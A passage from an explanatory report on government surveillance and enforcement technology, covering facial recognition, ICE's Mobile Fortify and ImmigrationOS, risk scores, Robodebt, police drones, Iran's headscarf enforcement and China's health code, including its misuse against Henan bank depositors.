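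Eight of the 10 false alerts involved Black people. The Met said the sample was very small and that any imbalance was not statistically significant, according to BBC News' *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts*. The sample is small, but the claim about significance is hard to accept without seeing the calculation. About 14 per cent of Londoners are Black. Even if 40 per cent of the people passing the cameras had been Black, a system equally likely to misidentify anyone would produce eight or more such alerts out of ten by chance only about once in 80 times. The algorithm may not be the only cause, because people who look alike tend to share an ethnic background. Even with good software, a watchlist with a high proportion of Black people will therefore produce more false matches among Black passers-by.

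### Mobile Fortify

In the United States, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) officers use a face-matching phone app, Mobile Fortify, to find out who somebody is. A London camera only checks whether a passer-by is one of about 18,000 people, and for nearly everyone it finds no match. An internal email told staff to use Mobile Fortify "to identify people whose identity ICE officers do not know", according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* (2025).

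An officer using Mobile Fortify, a facial recognition app used by ICE, photographs a face or captures fingerprints. The app sends these to Customs and Border Protection (CBP), whose software compares them with government records and returns possible matches with biographical details. Just Futures Law (2026), an advocacy group, says the results can also include immigration judges' decisions and any deportation order. The app went into operation on 20 May 2025, according to DHS AI Explorer, which reproduces the Department of Homeland Security's official inventory of AI uses. Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* reports that NEC supplies the matching technology. The databases the app searches hold more than 1.2 billion face images, and agents have used it on American protesters as well as suspected undocumented immigrants, according to Bloomberg Government's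 *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026).

A larger database gives the software more chances to find a look-alike. If the person in front of the officer isn't in the database, any match is wrong. Even a correct match can lead to an out-of-date record, such as one created before the person became a citizen.

In at least one reported case, ICE wrongly decided that a US citizen could be deported "based on biometric confirmation of his identity". The case appears in a coalition letter from EPIC (2025), a privacy group that wants ICE to stop using the face recognition app Mobile Fortify. The letter says that CBP, which developed the app, does not treat a face match as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem. The coalition knows of no American law enforcement agency other than ICE whose policy treats a match as proof of identity. DHS has defended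 the app as lawful and has told reporters that it runs at a high matching threshold. That may be true, but outsiders cannot calculate the app's error rate without a public log like London's.

The Met has started a trial with a similar tool under tighter rules. From November 2026, 100 officers can photograph a person and search the force's custody pictures, according to UKNIP's *Met Police launch handheld facial recognition trial in London*. On the street, they may do this only if they believe the person has committed a recordable offence and suspect that he or she has refused to give details or given false ones. They must first try other reasonable ways to identify the person.

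### Joining records

Data fusion starts with a name and joins records from separate sources into one searchable profile of a person. Databases rarely share an identity number, so software compares names, birth dates and addresses to estimate whether two records belong to the same person. It again needs a threshold for counting two records as a match. The software can give one person another's criminal record if the threshold is too low, or split one person's records between two profiles if it is too high.

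Errors also accumulate when a profile combines several sources. If each of five sources is right about a given person 98 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all five are right in about 90 per cent of cases (0.98⁵), so roughly one profile in ten contains a mistake. The official sees the combined profile on a single page and may not be able to tell which source the mistake came from.

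ICE is building such a system, ImmigrationOS, with the American software company Palantir under a contract worth about $30 million, awarded in April 2025. The system is meant to help officials choose whom to arrest first, track people who leave the country on their own, and follow each case through to removal. The safety mandate is explicit in the contract record. OrangeSlices AI's *DHS ICE awards $30M Immigration Lifecycle Operating System (ImmigrationOS) sole source support* lists the presidential orders the system supports, including "Protecting the American People Against Invasion" and another against transnational criminal organisations.

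ICE held no competition. Its written reasons, which OrangeSlices AI also published, were that the Palantir software it had already bought was connected to its data and approved for use at ICE, and that no other supplier could deliver in time. According to the ACLU, ICE's older case-management system already combined large amounts of data from different sources and let users investigate individuals. The American Immigration Council's *ICE to Use ImmigrationOS by Palantir, a New AI System* also lists number-plate readings among the new system's data and warns that the system's design will shape who gets targeted, whatever Palantir's formal role.

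Palantir says, in a statement in 404 Media's *This Is Palantir’s Justification for Building ICE’s Master Database*, that its tools promote efficiency, transparency and accountability and help its customers treat people fairly. A complete record could spare someone a wrongful arrest, for example by showing that a court has granted protection. DHS declined to answer questions about ImmigrationOS from The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) and said only that it looks "holistically" at technology that can meet its operational needs. Neither Palantir nor DHS has published error figures, so these claims are hard to test.

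### Scoring risk

Once the records are in one place, software can rank the people in them. A risk score estimates the likelihood of an outcome, such as a new offence or a missed court date. Developers take past cases in which the outcome is known, find which features went with it, and give each feature a weight. The software adds up the weights of the features a new person has, and officials act on scores above a threshold.

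Recorded outcomes are often poor measures of the outcomes that matter. Arrest records, for example, depend partly on where officers patrol. A model trained on them can rate a heavily patrolled area as more dangerous, which then leads to more patrols and arrests there.

Definitions of fairness can also conflict mathematically. COMPAS is a commercial score that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants in a Florida county who were not arrested again, Black people were about twice as likely as white people to have received a higher-risk rating. The developer replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups.

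Both statements can be true. In an invented example, groups A and B each have 1,000 people, of whom 500 in A and 200 in B will be arrested again. In both groups, the score flags 60 per cent of the people who will be arrested again, and 60 per cent of those it flags are arrested again. It flags 500 people in group A and 200 in group B. This means it wrongly flags 200 of the 500 people in group A who are not arrested again, or 40 per cent, but only 80 of the 800 in group B, or 10 per cent. As long as the recorded rates differ and the predictions are imperfect, no adjustment can equalise all three measures. Officials who buy the score still have to decide which kind of unfairness they will accept.

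### What language models add

Until recently, software could do little with most of what the state collected, because it was ordinary language or video. A keyword search for "bomb" returns film reviews and misses a threat that doesn't use the word. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can process messages by meaning, translate them, pull out names and addresses, and write a summary for an officer. Related models can search video for someone who matches a description, such as "a man with a red rucksack".

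DHS already makes modest use of language models. A contractor uses commercially available ones to review and sort the tips that the public sends to ICE, according to FedScoop. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that law enforcement was the department's most common use of AI in 2025.

Software appeals to agencies because it saves labour. Suppose an agency receives 100,000 messages a day and a person takes two minutes to read each one. Reading them all would take over 3,300 hours, or more than 400 eight-hour shifts, every day. A model could do it for a small fraction of the cost, so the agency would no longer have to decide which messages are worth reading.

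But the base-rate problem applies here too. If 10 of those messages contain a real threat and the model wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, staff will get about 1,000 false alarms a day. Language models can also misread a joke or add something to a summary that isn't in the original. An officer who reads only the summary won't notice, and reading every original would lose much of the saving.

### Robodebt

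Software doesn't need to be advanced to do great harm. Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments, used simple averaging and no AI. From 2016, software took a person's yearly income from tax office records, divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average, and compared that with the income the person had reported each fortnight while claiming benefits. If the average was higher, the software calculated a debt.

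The method fails for anyone with irregular work. A hypothetical student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job and claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her yearly income would be A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight. The software would count that A$500 as unreported income in every fortnight she was on benefits. If the rules cut benefits by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, she would get a bill for A$200 a fortnight, or A$2,600 in all, when she owed nothing.

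Previously, staff investigated such discrepancies and could ask employers for payroll records. Under Robodebt, the recipient had to explain the difference, sometimes with payslips from several years earlier. If they didn't reply or couldn't find the papers, the software used the average. Cases rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, which was possible only because the government had stopped checking the discrepancies itself.

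A driver who contests a French speeding fine can ask for the photograph, but Robodebt's recipients had no comparable evidence to dispute, because an average doesn't show what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Many paid because they assumed the government's figures were right, and debt collectors pursued others. The mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debts gave evidence to a royal commission.

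In November 2019 the government conceded in the Federal Court that a debt calculated in this way was not lawful. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million on about 470,000 debts. In its 2023 report, the royal commission called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that officials had received legal advice against income averaging before the scheme began.

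## How do police drones move from watching to enforcing?

Unlike a fixed camera, a police drone can fly to a person, follow them and talk to them through a loudspeaker. American police increasingly run drone as first responder (DFR) programmes, which send a drone from a fixed dock to an emergency call before officers arrive. The Californian city of Chula Vista started the first one in 2018 to show officers what they were about to face. Police still use drones mostly to watch, but some forces now also use them to identify cars, order people to leave a place and collect evidence for fines. A few governments have used them to gas or kill people.

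### One flight, and who decides what

A couple were screaming at each other at a bus stop in Chula Vista when somebody called 911. Police launched a 13-pound (6 kg) drone from a rooftop a mile away, according to the WIRED article excerpted in HITB's *The Age of the Drone Police Is Here*. It flew across the city at 392 feet (about 120 metres), recording as it passed near a preschool and a church. The live video went to an officer in the police station, the department's operations centre, and the phone of the officer racing to the scene.

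Drone operators at the Chula Vista Police Department listen to 911 calls live so that they can launch a drone at once, even while the caller is still talking. Operators in Cincinnati also listen in and pick out the calls where a drone might help, according to Police1's *The hidden return on DFR*, an account of a conference session sponsored by the drone maker Skydio.

Software now does much of the flying. *The BVLOS Revolution Continues*, by Player and Stoltz of Skydio, describes how this works on the company's drones. The software plots a route around buildings and terrain and keeps the drone below its height limit. If the battery runs low or the connection drops, the drone flies home, and if it loses control it opens a parachute. One operator can supervise up to four drones on a single map, take manual control of any of them with a click, or order them all to stop. When one drone's battery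 runs low during a long incident, the operator sends another to replace it. The Las Vegas police were the first to get permission to work this way. According to Skydio, the permission limits the drones to a range of three miles and a height of 200 feet except close to buildings, and bars them from flying over people without the parachute.

Software now flies the drone to the call, but people still make nearly all the decisions that matter to whoever is on the ground. They decide which calls get a drone, what its camera looks at, what the picture means and whether to send officers. Calling these drones autonomous can obscure this. Fernández reports in *Called 911?* that New York's drones "fly autonomously" to selected priority calls, including gunshot alerts from a network of microphones, but the police deploy them remotely from station houses.

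The drone operator can also decide that no officer needs to go to the scene. A senior Cincinnati police official said that this happens 21 per cent of the time, often because the crashed cars have already left or someone has cleared the road. It saves a lot of work, but it relies on the operator reading the scene correctly from above, and an operator with four live incidents on the screen can't watch all of them closely. The aviation regulator asks whether one pilot can fly several aircraft safely, but a pilot who can do that could still miss what is happening on the ground.

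### How many police forces do this?

A drone pilot in the United States normally has to keep the aircraft in sight, so a drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programme needs a waiver from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to fly beyond that range. Until 2025, an agency had to write its own safety case, which could take months. In April 2025 the FAA switched to standard checklists that agencies fill in and email back. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the first applications arrived on 15 April and that the FAA approved several within three days.

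The FAA granted 976 waivers for this kind of flying between 2018 and April 2025, and another 410 in the first two months of the new process. Together these account for the total of about 1,400 given by EFF (2025), a digital-rights group critical of police drones. By February 2026, more than 1,000 agencies had a waiver under the new process, according to records EFF obtained. The FAA's online list had 1,600 entries by the end of November 2026.

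Adding 976 to 1,600 would not give the number of police forces. The FAA doesn't renew the old approvals when they expire, so an agency that wants to keep flying has to apply for the new kind and then appears in both counts. The online list also includes fire departments, a state university and the Federal Air Marshal Service, and one station of the San Bernardino County sheriff has its own entry.

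A waiver also doesn't mean that a programme exists. In *Part 91 Public Aircraft/Public Safety Operations Certificate of Waiver and Authorization (CoW/A)* (2025), the FAA describes DFR as "a concept, not a special set of flight regulations", and it doesn't count the agencies that have put the concept into practice. Flock Safety, one of several companies selling these programmes, had contracts with 85 police departments in February 2026, according to Law360. There are therefore probably hundreds of programmes running, but that is a guess.

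Estimates of how many departments fly any kind of drone differ more widely. Axios' *How San Diego police are using AI-powered drones* (2025) gives 1,500 for late 2024, while the Czech magazine Euro.cz, drawing on a Wall Street Journal article, gives more than 6,000. The number is unlikely to have quadrupled that quickly, so the figures are presumably based on different definitions.

Permission for one pilot to fly several drones is still rare. The standard waiver is based on one pilot per drone, and by March 2026 only 14 organisations had a multi-drone waiver, 13 police or sheriff's departments and one New York electricity utility. Twelve of the 14 got theirs that month. Player and Stoltz report that the FAA created a streamlined process for public safety agencies then, so the number may grow quickly.

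A permanent federal rule, Part 108, would let drones routinely fly beyond the pilot's sight and reduce the need for waivers. The FAA proposed it on 7 August 2025, and Congress had given the agency 16 months from then to finish it, until 7 December 2026. On 3 December, the final text was still with the White House's regulatory review office, where it had been since 10 July, according to AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule*.

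The waivers deal with air safety. Most of the debate over the new rule does too, such as when a light aircraft must give way to a drone. DroneXL points out that a waiver doesn't settle what a city may film or how long it may keep the footage. Those limits have to come from other rules, such as California's requirement for public approval of police drones.

### What Chula Vista sent its drones to

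Chula Vista has the longest record of any drone-as-first-responder (DFR) programme, and it publishes the route and reason for each flight. By 8 May 2026, its drones had gone to more than 25,000 calls, according to DroneXL (2026). They played a part in 4,138 arrests, though police would surely have made some of those arrests without them. On 4,629 calls, a little under one in five, no patrol officer had to attend.

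Many of the calls concerned people who were behaving oddly or causing trouble. Disturbances made up 37 per cent of the first 2,500 or so calls and psychological evaluations 16 per cent, according to the Chula Vista Police Department's *A New Approach to Mentally Ill Calls for Service in Chula Vista* (2020). Western City reported that after three years and 8,400 incidents, disturbances were still the largest category at 27 per cent, followed by domestic violence at 14 per cent and traffic collisions at 12 per cent.

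These categories don't show how serious a call was, since a disturbance can be a drunk man singing or a man with a knife. In UAS Vision's *Inside Chula Vista's Drone Program*, a police official says the drones go only to "high-priority calls". That is hard to reconcile with WIRED's analysis of nearly 10,000 flights between July 2021 and September 2023, as quoted by Slashdot, which found that police routinely sent drones to shoplifting, vandalism and loud music. The Marshall Project (2023) looked at one week of flights and found that drones were sent to calls about public indecency and welfare checks as well as robberies and assaults.

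The programme also grew, from about 1,000 drone responses in 2019 to 4,600 in 2023, when drones went to 5 per cent of all calls to the department, according to Government Technology. Once a drone and its operator are in place, another flight costs almost nothing, so it isn't surprising that some are for minor complaints.

Police have a decent argument for sending a drone to a minor call. The department's 2020 paper starts with a case in a nearby city where an officer shot and killed a man during a mental health call. A camera overhead can show that a man is unarmed before any officer is close enough to shoot him, and if the trouble has already ended, no armed officer needs to come. But the burden falls on everyone under the flight path. WIRED found that poorer residents had far more exposure to the drones, largely because more 911 calls came from their neighbourhoods. Some of them welcomed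 the drones. Reason's *Police Flew Drones Over One California City Nearly 20,000 Times* mentions a man who said the drones made him feel safer, especially after a stranger had tried to steal his child. More than 300 flights had passed over his apartment complex.

WIRED could not link about one in ten of Chula Vista's police drone flights to a particular call, according to Axios' *Chula Vista is pioneering police drones* (2024). The city's police say they don't use drones for random surveillance, and poor record-keeping might explain some of the unlinked flights. Other forces openly fly drones without a call. The neighbouring San Diego police flew 110 drone operations in the year to June 2025, and inewsource (2026) reports that some of them monitored events such as Comic-Con, a marathon and the Pride parade. These uses are still far from the continuous filming of a whole city, as in Baltimore's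 aircraft programme, which a federal appeals court ruled against in 2021.

### Reading number plates

A drone that reads number plates can identify people as well as watch them, because a plate leads to a registered owner. Flock Safety, which also makes roadside plate readers, added plate reading to its drones in 2025. The company claims the drones can read a plate from up to 2,000 feet (about 600 metres) away, according to Truthout's *First Came the Flock Cameras. Now Local Cops Want Autonomous Drones*. Law360 reports that the readings go into a database that connects more than 4,800 law enforcement agencies. Flock says it keeps the data for 30 days, but a customer can change that period.

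Hours of San Francisco police drone footage leaked through Skydio's website in 2026, giving a rare look at how officers use such cameras. Beryl Lipton, a researcher at EFF, told Truthout that the police were doing a lot of "locking onto license plates and, particularly, people". When locked on, the drone kept its camera on a car or a person and steered itself to follow. This doesn't prove that software looked up the plates, although adding plate lookups to recorded video takes little extra work.

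A drone with a plate reader could log every car parked along its route to a fight, creating a record of people's whereabouts that has nothing to do with the call. Police can reduce this risk by pointing the camera away from the ground until the drone arrives. Tucson adopted this rule for a one-year trial announced in December 2026, according to KJZZ's *Tucson launches drone program to assist police and fire departments* (2026), and Chula Vista says its operators do much the same. The rule works only if operators follow it, so a public flight log would be more convincing if it recorded the camera's direction as well as the route.

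### Giving orders by loudspeaker

In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, Chula Vista's police used drones to broadcast public health announcements to homeless encampments. Police can use the same loudspeakers to give orders.

In Sunny Isles Beach, Florida, police drones began patrolling the beach one summer at night, when it is closed, according to Euro.cz. An operator can hold a drone over somebody, shine a spotlight on them and play a message telling them to leave.

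Using a drone to order people off a closed beach is a small case of containment, since the city is restricting where people may be and a machine delivers the instruction. It is also patrol, because nobody has called 911 and the drone is looking for people who are breaking a rule. Chula Vista says its drones don't do this. Closing the beach may be justified, since a swimmer in trouble at 3 a.m. has nobody to help. An officer with a flashlight could give the same order, but would need much longer to search the beach, and the person could explain or argue.

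Sunny Isles Beach is also among the 14 holders of the multi-drone waiver, so one employee could in principle patrol with four drones. A person still operates the drones and decides whom to address. Software that can spot a human shape on sand at night could fairly easily do both the spotting and the messaging, leaving people only to deal with anyone who stayed.

### Collecting evidence for fines

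Police in northern California have used drones to gather evidence for penalties. Their drone searches for illegal fireworks during Independence Day celebrations led to more than $300,000 in fines, according to Euro.cz. Elk Grove, a city near Sacramento, first used drones for this in 2024, and they have since helped it deal with hundreds of violations. Fireworks start fires in California's dry July. Officers on the ground usually find the street too late to catch the culprits, but a drone can show which garden the rockets come from.

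But knowing which garden the fireworks came from doesn't identify who lit them. In the nearby city of Citrus Heights, a homeowner was fined because his tenants had set off illegal fireworks at the house. He eventually got the fine cancelled because he hadn't known what they were doing. The evidence identified the owner rather than the offender, as can happen with French speeding fines.

A lawyer commenting on the case objected that the police were looking into people's gardens and homes. A fireworks patrol has to film private property, including that of neighbours who are only having a barbecue, whereas a speed camera films a public road where drivers expect enforcement.

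Fines may also change which flights seem worthwhile. Sending a drone to help at a car crash costs the city money, but a flight that finds fireworks brings in fines. There is no evidence that revenue drove the Californian patrols, but officials in a city with a tight budget will notice the difference. Police in America and elsewhere also use drones to watch for drivers who ignore road signs. The Czech police have almost 200 drones and use some to detect traffic offences.

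### Iran's headscarf law

Iran has used drones, cameras and number plates to enforce its penal code's ban on women appearing in public without a headscarf. In September 2022 Mahsa Amini, aged 22, died in custody after the morality police arrested her over her clothing, and protests spread across the country. The UN Human Rights Council then set up a fact-finding mission, which reported in March 2025 on how the state had turned to technology to enforce the ban.

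The UN fact-finding mission on Iran found that the authorities had flown drones over Tehran and southern Iran since April 2024 to check whether women were covering their hair in public. Amirkabir University in Tehran had installed facial recognition software at its entrance gate to find women with uncovered hair. The mission also described a phone app called Nazer, through which police and approved members of the public report an uncovered woman in a vehicle by entering its plate number, location and time. The system then sends the registered owner a text message warning that police may impound the vehicle if it happens again. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport.

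This case includes all five steps of a speeding fine, and as in France, the penalty reaches the car's owner. This gives taxi drivers and fathers a reason to police the women they drive. The mission describes the app in much more detail than the drones, and it doesn't establish how many women the state penalised because of a drone or a face match. Iran refused to let the investigators in, so they relied on witnesses, documents and public statements.

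Iran cites law, religion and public order as its grounds. When the police announced in April 2023 that they would use cameras to find women without headscarves, they said the purpose was to prevent "tension and conflicts" in enforcing the law. They also said that breaking the law damages the country's spiritual image and spreads insecurity. The government rejects the UN mission as politically motivated.

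The first of these reasons has some logic, since a text message is less likely than an arrest to end with a woman dead in a police station. But the conflict came from enforcing the rule, and a government could also avoid it by dropping the rule. The technology offered a way to keep the rule while making fewer arrests that could set off protests. The second reason shows how broadly a safety mandate can be interpreted, because uncovered hair puts nobody in physical danger. Parliament later passed a much harsher headscarf law, which the government put on hold in December 2024, but the surveillance continued under the older law.

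### Delivering force

EFF's review of 2025 lists tear gas among the things a police drone can carry. Police who want armed drones argue that a drone could stop a gunman without putting an officer in his line of fire. The counterargument is that having no officer present removes one of the main reasons for using force. Police may shoot to protect themselves or others from an immediate threat, and an operator at a desk is in no danger. The operator also sees the scene through a camera, and attacking takes less effort and causes less fear than it would for someone standing there.

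Since 2018, US federal law has forbidden anyone to fly a drone with a dangerous weapon attached without the FAA's permission. The states differ mainly over weapons that aren't designed to kill. North Dakota's 2015 law bans only lethal weapons on police drones. The original bill would have banned all weapons, but legislators narrowed it, which left tear gas and stun guns permissible under state law. Virginia forbids its police to deploy weaponised drones. A 2023 Illinois law bans both lethal and non-lethal weapons on police drones, including chemical irritants. After a gunman killed seven people at a parade in 2022, Illinois legislators used the same law to let police fly drones over parades and other public events for safety, but banned facial recognition software on board. The American supplier Axon made the best-known proposal for a drone with a stun gun, then withdrew it.

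On 13 February 2024, police in the Indian state of Haryana used drones to drop tear gas canisters on protesting farmers at Shambhu, on the border with Punjab. Thousands of farmers were marching towards Delhi to demand guaranteed crop prices. The police said they were responding to people who threw stones and tried to break through the barricades. Officials in Punjab objected that the drones had crossed into their state, and some farmers flew kites to tangle the drones' rotors.

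Police operators controlled these drones. A launcher on the ground has a limited range, so its gas mostly reaches the people nearest the barricade, while a drone can drop gas on people at the back, who may not know that anyone has thrown a stone.

Haiti's government has gone much further, in a far worse emergency. Since March 2025, a task force set up by Prime Minister Alix Didier Fils-Aimé has attacked gangs with small drones carrying explosives. The gangs control most of the capital, Port-au-Prince, and the UN estimates that gang violence killed more than 5,600 people in 2024. The task force works with contractors from Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince, who founded the American military contractor Blackwater.

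In March 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that these strikes had killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 by late January. The dead included 17 children and 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to a gang. They make up about 5 per cent of the deaths, but the true share may well be higher, because no court examined whether the others were gang members. Gang membership would not by itself make a killing lawful, because international human rights law allows police to kill intentionally only when it is strictly unavoidable to protect life. The UN human rights office has said that most of the strikes were probably unlawful.

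People also directed the Haitian strikes, flying the drones by live video, and there is no evidence that software chose the targets. On 20 September 2025 a strike hit the Cité Soleil district, where a gang leader was about to hand out presents to children for his birthday. Relatives and activists said the strike killed at least eight children.

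## How can software restrict where people go?

China's health code restricted movement by displaying a colour on people's phones, which they carried to checkpoints and which determined whether they could go in. Officials therefore didn't have to find people first, as a drone operator does when ordering somebody off a beach. The health code is the largest known case of guided containment. Within months of its launch, it covered more than 300 cities and at least 900 million users, according to Liang's *COVID-19 and Health Code* (2020).

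China's health code started as a way to loosen restrictions. In January 2020, China had cut travel between regions and closed off housing compounds, measures it could not sustain for long. Cong, in *From Pandemic Control to Data-Driven Governance*, describes how community workers went door to door collecting information and handing out paper passes, which was slow and error-prone and could also spread the virus. Shenzhen and Hangzhou launched the first health codes in the second week of February. Tencent and Alibaba, technology companies based in those cities, adapted software they already used to manage their own employees.

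### How the software chose a colour

A user opened the code inside WeChat or Alipay, apps that most Chinese people already had for messages and payments, and entered their name, national ID number, home address, state of health and recent travel. The software combined these answers with location data from phone masts and public transport, and with scans made at entrances. Each shop or metro station displayed its own QR code, and scanning it recorded on a server that the person had been there and when. According to Thornton (2023), a political scientist at Oxford, local government departments added their own data, such as where confirmed cases were concentrated and how many people had passed through a place.

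A green code let its holder move freely. Yellow meant a week of quarantine and red meant two. Cong reports that users had to declare normal health on the app for seven or 14 days in a row to return to green. Thornton adds that they needed a series of negative tests.

*Digital risk distribution and COVID-19* points out that the authorities never published exactly how the software turned the data into a colour, and that phone location, accurate to 10 or 20 metres at best, is too coarse for effective contact tracing. Someone could therefore get a red code just because their phone had been in the wrong district.

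In *Living in the era of codes*, Yu (2022) retells a story that circulated in Chinese chat groups in August 2021. Bad weather forced a plane bound for Lhasa to divert to Chengdu, then a high-risk area, and the passengers protested because landing there would turn their codes yellow. The captain suggested that they keep their phones off. They did, and half an hour later they flew on to Lhasa with green codes. The story may have been embellished, but it is consistent with how the system worked.

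Local governments could also change the rule. Thornton reports that in Suzhou, Alibaba's engineers altered the algorithm at the request of officials who wanted to track "key populations". The officials could mark the city's 8 million migrant workers as provisionally safe and easily withdraw that status.

Because of this local control, some cities had their own code as well as the provincial one, and people complained of "one person, six codes". The central government launched a national platform, but *China's health code* (2022), a briefing paper from the National University of Singapore, says that provinces resisted sharing data with it as much as they could. According to Thornton, a data official in Hangzhou explained that local departments didn't want to surrender the data because it gave them power.

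### The people at the door

The colour on a person's phone kept them out only if somebody at the entrance checked it and turned them away. For *Seeing Like a State, Enacting Like an Algorithm*, Liu (2021) interviewed 38 users between April and June 2020, and they described a great deal of manual work. One community worker had to put iron fences around an old housing estate because it had too many entrances. Residents kept breaking the fence or jumping over it, so extra staff had to patrol it, accompanied by police. She said the police hardly ever arrested anyone, "but the uniform helps".

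Door staff could be much laxer than the software. Many small shops skipped the check because they wanted customers, and at one housing compound in Shanghai, anyone who spoke the local dialect could enter without being checked. Staff elsewhere accepted old screenshots.

Officials could also be stricter than the software. A journalist who had spent the lockdown near Wuhan got a green code after a month of quarantine. Local government staff then messaged him that the colour came from "big data" and that local policy would determine whether he could go out. They kept him at home for another two weeks. Senior officials could be punished for an outbreak in their area, so they had a strong reason to add their own checks rather than trust a green code.

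The system shut out some people who had done nothing risky. A student in Tianjin had his code turn red for no reason he knew of, and he couldn't get an explanation from the hotline. The code turned green again at 2 a.m., also without explanation. A man who had just finished quarantine in Guangzhou had a broken phone and no money, so he walked more than 20 kilometres into the city with a paper map. Liu's interviewees were 29 years old on average, and all but one had only ever had green codes, so their accounts can't show how often such errors happened.

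Older people had the most trouble, since many had no smartphone or couldn't work the app. After videos of their difficulties caused public anger, the central government ruled in late 2020 that scanning a code must not be the only way to enter a building. The companies added functions that let people show a code for a relative or a stranger. One person interviewed for Yu's research used this in late 2021 to help an old man just after a bus driver had made him get off. She said the driver was sobbing because he might have lost his job if he had let the man ride.

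### Compulsory without a law

No clear law obliged anyone to install the health code. Thornton calls it "quasi-compulsory", and Yu describes "soft coercion". The bus driver's fear suggests how the coercion worked. The central government made companies, public institutions and residential communities responsible for keeping the virus out, and they protected themselves by refusing people without a green code, so someone who declined to use the app couldn't take the metro or enter the office.

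This also left people with less to contest than a driver who gets a speeding fine. Someone turned away from a supermarket could argue only with the security guard, who hadn't chosen the colour.

### The grid

Much of the labour came from grid management, a system that China had been building since 2004. It divides a city into small cells and assigns staff to each. The smallest cells cover about 10,000 square metres and have several workers each. Thornton traces the system to two local trials. Beijing's Dongcheng district used its grid mainly to settle disputes before they turned into unrest, while the city of Zhoushan used its own mostly to deliver public services. National policy endorsed both purposes in 2013, and by the end of 2016, 93 per cent of urban and rural communities reported having a grid system.

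Workers in the cells report to digital command centres. In Zhejiang province, an app launched in 2017 collected information from residents for a command centre. Large screens there showed live video and charts of the public mood, with problem areas flashing red. Staff at the centre sent instructions to grid workers, local officials and volunteers.

Within a day of the Wuhan lockdown, the National Health Commission ordered local governments to use the grid against the virus. Grid workers contacted households, monitored residents' movements and reported anything unusual. The health code replaced their paper passes, but the workers still collected some of the data behind the colours and policed the entrances. By law they could not seal off a building or force their way into a home. Thornton argues that the code helped make up for this because it looked like a national, scientific standard and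 so gave their work a legitimacy it otherwise lacked. A government that bought the same software without such a workforce would get much less control from it.

### An alert without a gate

Apple and Google announced a very different system in April 2020, which their *Exposure Notifications Frequently Asked Questions* (2020) describes. Each phone broadcasts a random string of numbers over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link, and changes the string every 10 to 20 minutes. Nearby phones store the strings they receive. If a user tests positive and agrees to report it, the health authority publishes a list that includes the keys for that person's recent strings. Every phone in the system downloads the list at least once a day and checks it against its stored strings. If any match, the phone may alert its owner and suggest what to do next.

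The comparison took place on the phone, so no server held a record that a particular person was at risk. Apple and Google also barred apps that used the system from asking for location, and users could turn the system off at any time. The system therefore gave officials no list of people to keep off the metro and no status they could change.

This protected people from the state but limited what health officials could do. A user could ignore the alert and go to work, and a government couldn't use the system to decide who could safely return to a factory. China's code did help with that decision. Cong argues that it was a technology for controlling the population rather than strictly a contact-tracing tool. That seems right, although governments have also controlled movement to fight epidemics for centuries.

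### Red codes for bank customers

On 18 April 2022, several small banks in Henan province froze their customers' savings because of a suspected fraud involving a shareholder, who had fled. The banks said they were upgrading their systems. Tham (2022) puts the frozen deposits at $178 million or more, while the financial magazine Caixin, cited in Hong Kong Free Press' *China Covid pass system allegedly used to block protest* (2022), estimated up to $1.5 billion. The banks had found customers all over the country through online platforms that offered high interest. Some of these customers protested in the provincial capital, Zhengzhou, in May, and hundreds planned to return on 13 June.

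That weekend, depositors' codes began to turn red. According to the Associated Press' *Residents say China used health tracker for crowd control* (2022), police questioned one woman at her hotel, and she told them she had come to withdraw money. Her code turned red shortly afterwards, despite a recent negative test, and a pandemic worker took her to a quarantine hotel. A man's code turned red at Zhengzhou's train station, and police took him into custody. They made him leave the city, and a few hours later his code turned green again. Another depositor hadn't travelled at all, but her code turned red after she scanned a photo of a Zhengzhou entrance code posted in a group chat.

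Henan authorities first suggested a database glitch. But three depositors told Tham that they knew people who had no frozen savings and whose codes stayed green after they registered to travel to Henan. The story spread on social media, and an account run by the Communist Party's main newspaper demanded that whoever was responsible be held to account. Zhengzhou's disciplinary authorities opened an investigation that Friday and published their findings the following Wednesday.

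China Daily's *Culprits punished in Henan health code scandal* reports that investigators found officials had given red codes to 1,317 depositors for reasons unrelated to the epidemic. Of the depositors, 446 had scanned entrance codes after arriving in Zhengzhou, and the other 871 were elsewhere. Feng Xianbin, head of "social governance" at the city's epidemic command centre, and his deputy, Zhang Linlin, made the decision. Feng was also a senior official of the party commission that oversees the city's police and courts. Two officials, responsible for social stability and for managing health codes, carried out the decision with a deputy manager of the city's big data company.

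Feng lost his party and government posts. Zhang received a serious warning and a demotion, and the other three received demerits. These were disciplinary penalties, and a lawyer quoted in Sixth Tone's *Zhengzhou Officials Punished Over Red Health Code Saga* said it was up to police or other investigators to determine legal liability. The announcement left out how the officials had obtained the list of the banks' customers, which they needed to target anyone.

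Two weeks later, on 7 and 8 July, a smaller number of depositors in several provinces again found their codes red although they hadn't left their cities. Feng (2022), in *Health Codes of Depositors at Henan’s Rural Banks Mysteriously Turn Red Again*, describes about ten cases and reports a message on the screen: "Henan province rates your health risk level as high." Sixth Tone interviewed nine depositors for *Henan Bank Depositors Continue to Worry About Red Health Code* (2022). One, a woman in Shandong, said her code turned green within minutes of a call to Zhengzhou's hotline. About 400 depositors had planned to arrive in Zhengzhou that Friday.

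The city's data bureau blamed technical problems during an overnight upgrade and said it had fixed them by 8 a.m. That could be true, since reporters were looking for depositors and would not have noticed other people with the same fault. But if the fault mainly affected depositors, the most likely innocent explanation is that June's list was still in the system and the upgrade had reactivated it, which would also be worrying.

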